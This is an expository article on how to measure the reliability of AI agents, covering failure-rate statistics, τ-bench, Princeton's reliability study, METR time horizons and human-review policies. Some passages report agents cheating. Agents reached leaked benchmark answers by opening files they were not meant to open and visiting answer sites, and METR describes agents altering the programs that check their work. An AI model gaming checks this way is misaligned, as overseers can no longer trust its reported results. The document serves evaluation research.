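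Repeating those 300 tasks more times adds little, because the results can never carry more information than 600 independent runs, whereas 3,000 unrelated tasks run once each would count as 3,000 independent runs. These figures are only a rough guide when a test produces no failures, because nobody can then estimate the correlation between failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this uncertainty in the calculation by having the assessor state in advance how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

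The tests must also resemble the agent's real work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs a program will meet in use. The same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, they write, and nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. If the shop tests its agent on requests from October, it learns little about how the agent will do in January, when people return Christmas presents that somebody else paid for.

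Fraud makes this worse because fraudsters choose which requests to send. A message that tricks the agent into paying might appear only once in a million ordinary requests, so 3,000 clean runs would almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day.

Even a representative sample can miss a weakness in a small group of cases. If 1% of requests concern gift cards, 3,000 runs without a failure include only about 30 of them, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for that group. The shop could correctly claim less than one failure in 1,000 requests overall even if the agent mishandled nearly one in ten gift card requests.

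A single failure rate also mixes mild mistakes with severe ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a program that monitors a driverless car and decides at each moment whether to intervene. It can fail by braking needlessly or by letting the car continue into danger. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were needless braking and how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that assessors who use such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

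For the refund agent, auditors can avoid the problem by recording the type and cost of each mistake and calculating a separate bound for the expensive ones. If they check 3,000 decisions and find 30 trivial mistakes but no expensive ones, they can still put the rate of expensive mistakes below one in 1,000. That bound would be the same if they had found no trivial mistakes.

### Failure rates too low to test

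By the rule of three, a claim of less than one failure in a million runs needs three million runs without a failure. The shop would need 41 years to collect them. Some software has to be far more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10^9) hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

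In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test such software. Their example was a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about one failure every 10 billion hours. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. A single failure would also give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

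Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They asked what someone with no other information should believe after watching a program run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, the program has a 50% chance of running for at least another t hours without failing. An observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to another billion.

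Neither paper found an easy way to avoid this much testing. One option was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

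A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the corrected program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions after each complaint therefore can't simply combine the runs from before and after a rewrite.

The other candidate was redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails once in a million executions, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder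 than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A shop that uses a second AI model to check its refund agent also can't multiply the two error rates together. It would have to measure how often both models get the same request wrong.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that acts rarely but can be tested very fast. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days might be enough to test it to the flight standard. Some agents come closer to this than an aircraft does. An agent that closes a company's books once a month could work through thousands of invented month-ends in a simulation. But somebody still has to check whether each result was right, which can take longer than the run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and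 Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the method of judging the answers could be trusted.

They also corrected a common misreading of the 1993 paper, which people had cited as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

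In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Likewise, because the refund agent has a $200 cap, the shop doesn't need a test to rule out a huge payment.

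### Adding evidence from outside the test

Everything so far assumes that the test is the only evidence. An assessor who has good reason to trust a system before testing it should need fewer runs, and can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how many fewer. The assessor states their belief about the failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates it with the results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anybody can justify all those probabilities. When failures are very rare, the conclusion may depend more on these guesses than on the data.

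Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor states only how confident they are, before the test, that the system meets some ambitious goal. Many different priors would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Call the initial confidence θ, the goal g, and the less demanding bound that the assessor wants to claim b. For a clean record, the least favourable case is that a system which meets the goal only just meets it, and one which doesn't is only just worse than b. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is within b is at least:

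θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests, and the developers were aiming for one in 10,000. If the shop has good grounds to be 90% confident that they met that target, about 830 clean runs are enough. With 50% initial confidence it needs about 3,270, and with 10% about 5,700, nearly twice what the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents in driverless cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality, while their method requires 69 million with 90% initial confidence and 476 million with 10%.

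If the initial evidence concerns a goal of one failure in 10,000, the method can't support a claim of a lower failure rate, however long the system runs without failing, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. Once failures occur, the method can also require much more operation than the classical method. In one of the driverless-car examples, with 43 deaths on record, it required about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

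The reduction in testing therefore depends on whether the shop can justify its 90%. Zhao and colleagues name several kinds of evidence that could justify it. One is how many similar systems that passed the same checks proved free of dangerous faults in long use. Another is verification of a simple safety mechanism that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as a unit that brings the car to a stop. Failure-free simulation can add to the confidence. They don't list a vendor's assurance. They don't list the test itself either, since the same runs can't count as both the prior and the result.

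Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could often justify strong priors. If all of the last n products made with some method met their goal, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. Someone would also need to have shown that each of the eight met the goal, and that the new product is similar enough to be grouped with them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity. This standard is demanding for agents built on new AI models. Engineers can verify the payment cap with ordinary methods, but that justifies a strong prior only about the size of the payments.

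A similar problem arises whenever the system or its surroundings change. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim, and the manufacturer then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the original did, because the strong initial evidence concerned the old version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this approach to a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive through spring and summer. This also requires a justified belief that the new conditions are no worse.

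An agent's vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. If the shop has only the vendor's assurance that the new model is at least as good, its 3,000 failure-free runs are evidence only about the agent it used before the change.

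## Repeated-run tests and measurements of task length

Public tests of AI agents usually repeat each task three to eight times. They include far too few runs to establish a failure rate as low as one in 1,000, which requires 3,000 independent runs. But the repeats can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, which an average success rate doesn't show.

### pass^k and τ-bench

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on a test. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. A measure called pass^k distinguishes them by giving the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Agent A's pass^5 is 80%, because it solves the same tasks every time. Agent B's is 0.8^5, or 33%.

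Pass@k, which has a similar name, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Agent A's pass@5 is again 80%, while Agent B's is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. Pass@k is useful when someone will review the attempts and keep the best one, as a programmer might. An unattended agent usually gets one attempt, and the customer gets that result.

Testers estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs by calculating the share of sets of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

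An agent can have a higher pass^k than another and still make just as many mistakes. Agents A and B both get one task in five wrong, so each has about a 33% chance of handling five unrelated requests correctly. Agent A's mistakes are easier to find, though. If it mishandles gift cards every time, a few tests will reveal the problem, and the shop can send those requests to a clerk. Agent B may fail on any kind of request, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

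Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), of the customer-service software company Sierra, introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a simulated test of customer service for an airline and an online shop. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, use tools to look up and change records, and follow the airline's or shop's written policy. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

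GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the online shop, its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row, was below 25%.

Grading by the database is easy and objective, but a correct database doesn't prove that the agent behaved correctly. The agent may have changed a booking without checking the customer's identity, or given bad advice that the customer acts on a week later. If the right response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing can pass. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which makes the conversations harder by adding a telecoms setting where the customer can also use tools, much as in technical support, where part of the work happens on the customer's phone.

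Newer models also have difficulty repeating their successes. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, ran 18 models on routine business tasks. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a best pass^5 of 52%, from GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36%, and most of the weaker models scored in the teens or below. Toloka has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that better data might fix, which is a reason for some caution about the figures until someone else repeats the study.

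### Princeton's reliability study

pass^k covers only one way in which an agent can be unreliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured four, which they took from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. They use safety in a narrow sense, for how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

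The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It ran each model as an agent, with the necessary tools and software, on two tests. One was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each has a short correct answer, and people get more than 90% right. The other was τ-bench's airline tasks, of which the group used 26 after removing those with known errors.

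Their protocol calls for five runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its output, to zero. They then repeated the tests with three kinds of disturbance:

- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments but no change in meaning.
- The test software made tools fail, for example by timing out or returning a server error. It selected each call for a fault with a probability of 20%.
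- Tools returned the same information in a different format, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to judge, from the full record of the run, whether the agent had broken any rules.

The table below gives scores on the study's twelve metrics, taken from its online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Each score is an average across the two tests, and the best possible score is 1. Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) is the oldest of the 15 models and was small and cheap even for its time. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) is among the newest.

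| Metric | What it measures | Range over 15 agents | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome consistency | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Resource use | Whether runs take similar time and money | 0.68–0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
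| Fault robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Share kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Prompt robustness | Share kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
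| Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Compliance | Share of runs without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Over the same period, accuracy rose much more than most of these scores. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 16.7% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 71.1%.

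#### Consistency

For a task with an observed success rate p, outcome consistency starts from the variance of the results, p(1 − p), and divides it by 0.25, the largest value it can take. Subtracting the result from one gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Agent A, which always solves the same 80% of tasks, scores 1. Agent B has a true success rate of 0.8 on every task, so its score should be (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. With only five runs per task, however, Agent B would succeed on all five runs of some tasks by luck, and it would score about 0.49 on average. Using few runs therefore inflates the scores of inconsistent agents.

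An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1 for outcome consistency. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an outcome consistency of 0.76 with an accuracy of 20.5%, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. So a high consistency score isn't a reason to trust an agent unless its accuracy is also high.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency has hardly improved. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 in its basic setting (62.8% against 33.2%) but only slightly more consistent overall (0.61 against 0.59). Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can find more ways to solve a task. Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders.

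The four most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. This is encouraging, but it follows partly from their accuracy, since an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs has less room to be inconsistent than one that succeeds in half.

#### Robustness

Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which lost 38% of its GAIA accuracy when the researchers injected faults. But the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so the agent receives an error in only 2.1% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

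Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several agents lost more than a quarter of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading may start the agent on an entirely different web search. An agent that serves the public will also encounter rewording more often than any other disturbance.

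The Princeton group tested one disturbance at a time, but disturbances can occur together. For example, a customer may send a badly typed request while the payment system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a test that combines repeated runs, changes to the task and tool failures, with adjustable levels of each.

#### Predictability

Calibration improved more than any other measure in the table. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Older models often stated high confidence in work that was wrong, while recent ones, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, state confidence much closer to their real success rates. On τ-bench, the calibration score rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to about 0.9 for GPT-5.5.

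An agent's confidence can be well calibrated on average without showing which tasks it failed. An agent that states 70% confidence after every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a shop couldn't use its confidence to decide which cases to send to a clerk. Discrimination, which measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. GPT-5.2's discrimination score on the τ-bench tasks was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

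#### Safety

Recent agents break far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of its τ-bench runs, while Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports about 5% for GPT-5.2. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the mistake the shop would worry about with its refund agent.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. They weight low violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1, and GPT-5.2's violations on τ-bench averaged 0.625. "Medium" also covers some rather serious conduct, including violations that the GPT-4o judge scores between 6 and 8 out of 10. The judge's instructions label that range "high" and give the exposure of personal data as an example. The average is based on too few violations for the exact figure to mean much, but it gives little reason to think the remaining mistakes are harmless.

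### What the Princeton scores can support

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score to get an overall score. They leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. The overall score rises from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the best agent. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability.

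The reliability gains look small partly because the overall score starts from a high floor, since an agent that fails nearly everything can still score high for consistency and robustness. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect score was about 58% smaller than Claude 3 Haiku's in reliability and about 70% smaller in accuracy. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the headline result suggests. The evidence for slow progress is stronger for consistency than for the overall score.

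A buyer also can't convert an overall score of 0.87 into a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't estimate the probability of failure-free operation, because that would require an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of tasks. They offer their metrics as a first step and list several limits. They used two tests, each with one set of supporting software, and other software might change the results. An AI model judged the violations. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

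The tests are small as well. If an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks in all five runs, and the 130 runs were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 2.3%. If runs of the same task always ended the same way, there would be only 26 separate results, and the bound would be about 11%. The published scores may come from fewer runs, because the dashboard's τ-bench figures fit three runs per task better than five. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% is 47 successes out of 78 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage.

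Two agents with the same accuracy may fail very differently, as Agents A and B do, so measuring reliability separately from capability can add information. One objection is that this measures capability twice, since a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

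An agent's average success rate, a, limits how much a separate test of consistency can add. Its pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task, must lie between a^k and a. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, so it is worth measuring. At 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%, and a separate measurement adds little. Agents may reach that level quite soon on narrow, easy work, such as a shop's refund requests, even if they still fail the hardest tests researchers can devise. High accuracy is a much weaker reason to skip tests of robustness and safety. An agent that gets 99% of neatly written requests right may do far worse on messy ones, and its accuracy doesn't limit how much harm the remaining 1% can cause.

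### Errors in benchmarks and leaked answers

Repeated runs can't correct a fault in the test itself. The Princeton group used 26 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Some tasks were ambiguous, and a few asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

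If a task's answer key violates the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails the task. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all agents. Calibration also improved, because agents were no longer scored as overconfident for correct answers that the key marked wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, possibly because a good agent fails a task with a wrong key every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

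Errors like these limit the reliability that a test can measure. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, an agent that never errs will appear to fail 2% of the time, so a tester who wants to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000 has to check the keys first.

Agents can also get answers without doing the work. The Princeton group found three weaknesses in its own GAIA setup. The correct answer was in a file the agent could reach but was not meant to open, folder names revealed which test it was taking, and copies of the answers were available online. In many runs, the agent went straight to a website hosting them. The group removed the answers from the file, changed the folder names and blocked the common websites. It also fixed problems that had held agents back, including a missing component that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail.

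A leaked answer is especially misleading in a reliability test, because an agent that looks up the answer will be right on every run. Its consistency rises along with its accuracy, so repeating the test makes the false result look more certain.

The metrics can also contain mistakes. In an early version of the Princeton study, a statistical error gave an outcome consistency of zero to every task on which the runs didn't all agree. Four readers reported the error, and the final version corrects it. Agent B scores 0.49 under the corrected formula but would have scored about 0.33 under the old one, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

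### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. Task length again means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR uses software and staff to look for runs in which the agent cheated, and several people review those runs before it settles the scores.

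Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where H is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of H × 4^(−1/b). A small b means a flat curve, and so a large gap between the two horizons.

An agent may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

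METR explicitly rejects the idea that a two-hour time horizon means an agent can safely run for two hours without supervision. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent could also run for a week on short, easy jobs without its time horizon changing.

The 80% horizon is more relevant to unattended work than the 50% horizon, and it is much shorter. The table compares METR's estimates for two Anthropic models with the constant-hazard model's prediction that the 80% horizon is about 32% of the 50% horizon.

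| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer suite) | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 h 9 min |

Both models' 80% horizons were well below the prediction. A buyer who knew only Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and assumed a constant hazard would have overestimated its 80% horizon more than threefold. The newer model still fails one in five tasks at three hours, but that 80% horizon is nearly seven times longer than the one Claude Opus 4.5 had about half a year earlier. The comparison is inexact because the task suite changed.

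METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while assuming a constant chance of failure per minute gives about 4 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and the gap between them is a good reason not to estimate high reliability from results at 50% and 80%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the two it reports, but a buyer still wouldn't know how long they are now.

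The 50% figures are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected the estimates. The suite also has too few long tasks for the newest models, and METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable, so it gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

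Cheating can change a result far more than any of this. In METR's tests, an agent cheats when it exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by altering the program that checks its work. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It has not published a time horizon for any newer model.

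For someone who wants to leave an agent alone, the lower figure is more relevant, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the work. That figure may still underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR's reviewers look for cheating and can discount it, but when an agent runs unattended and alters a check, it appears to have passed and nobody investigates.

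Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar rates of growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The people whose completion times set the task lengths were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knows the company's code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so a two-hour horizon may cover much less than two hours of that employee's work.

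METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. An agent may write code that passes every automatic test but still needs more work before any company would use it.

### What repeated-run tests leave out

A mistake in a simulation does no real harm. When an agent refunds the wrong customer in τ-bench, the tester resets the database and starts the next run. Researchers can estimate how serious the mistake would have been, but they can't observe how much of the money a shop would recover or how many customers would leave. GAIA involves even less risk, because the agent only has to answer a question.

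The tests are also short, and their environments mostly stay the same. The Princeton group stopped τ-bench tasks after five minutes and GAIA tasks after ten. An agent that runs for months will encounter new products, revised policies and updated tools. If it keeps notes between tasks, an error in them can affect its work long afterwards, and five fresh runs of a five-minute task would not reveal that effect. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to check whether reliability has declined.

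Most of the inputs in these tests are honest. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks such as prompt injection. They did check whether agents gave in to customers who made emotional appeals or falsely claimed authority, but a simulated customer with a fixed goal doesn't keep trying new messages until one works, as a fraudster would. Consistency doesn't protect against fraudsters, because a message that tricks a perfectly consistent agent once will trick it every time.

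## Experiments on human review

An agent that makes too many mistakes to run alone may still save work if people check some of its cases. For example, a shop could let its refund agent finish the easy requests and send the doubtful ones to a clerk. A rule for dividing cases between the agent and a person is called an oversight policy. The shop's policy works only if it can tell which requests are doubtful and its clerks notice the mistakes in the ones they receive.

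### The READY procedure

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a way to find out how much review an agent needs. The researchers work at Scale AI, and READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. They measure the success rate of the agent and its reviewers together, in four steps:

1. Define success for the workflow. This can include how the agent did the work as well as whether its answer was right.
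2. Run the agent on representative cases, and divide the cases at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, choose the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a target success rate.
4. Freeze that policy and test it on the other half. It passes only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target.

The second half matters because a policy that performs best on one set of cases probably does so partly by luck. To allow for this, the researchers chose policies that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half. With that margin, 95% of policies passed the final test, compared with 46% without it.

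The researchers tested the procedure on audits of hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the time of the scan and the relevant blood results, apply a clinical guideline, and answer "yes", "no", or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous). Sixteen agents each handled the same 750 cases, and an answer counted as a success if it matched the reference verdict.

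Each agent also stated its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepted any verdict at or above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a clinician. If the policy accepts a share c of the verdicts, a share a of those are right, and clinicians resolve a share h of the others correctly, the overall success rate is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Raising the confidence threshold lowers c and so increases the clinicians' work. If the agent's confidence is informative, it also raises a.

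Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy without review on the first half of the cases (72.8% and 72.5%). Meeting a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of the held-out cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. If every review takes equally long, GPT-5.4 would take up about a third more of the clinicians' time.

Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was more confident in a correct verdict than in an incorrect one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Across the 16 agents, this percentage had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer can't tell from an accuracy score how much review an agent will need.

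The policy uses only the order of the confidence figures, so they don't have to be well calibrated. If an agent overstates its confidence by ten points every time, the company can raise the threshold by ten points. But the agent has to use enough different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and on the first half of the cases, only reviewing every case met the target.

Coarse confidence values can also distort comparisons between agents. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% to meet the target, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. The lowest threshold at which Qwen met the target raised its estimated success rate to 87%, well above the target. Some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 may also be due to coarse confidence values, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing agents over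 a range of targets.

A company can use signals besides confidence to choose which cases to review. The researchers tried sending a clinician every "indeterminate" verdict, along with any other low-confidence verdicts. On average, this needed slightly less review than using confidence alone (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), because the agents were wrong about half the time when they answered "indeterminate". The researchers had expected it to waste the clinicians' time, because "indeterminate" is sometimes the right answer.

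### The assumed reviewer and the low target

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, but did not measure this. They repeated the calculation with other values. The table gives the share of each agent's cases that clinicians would need to review to meet the 76% target.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
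| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between the two agents almost disappears when reviewers are perfect, but grows to 27 percentage points when they are right 80% of the time. The study's best-known result therefore depends on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured.

The assumption may also be too generous, because the policy sends clinicians the cases on which the agent was least confident. If those cases are hard for people too, clinicians will do worse on them than on average cases. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that reviewers must score about 68% for Claude Sonnet 5's policy to pass and about 81% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could test whether its clinicians reach that level on a sample of the referred cases.

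The target success rate of 76% is low for medical work, since it allows nearly one wrong verdict in four. With review, Claude Sonnet 5 reached an estimated 86% and GPT-5.4 an estimated 83%, but these figures include the assumed success of the clinicians. The published figures imply that the verdicts the policy accepted without review were right only about 84% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

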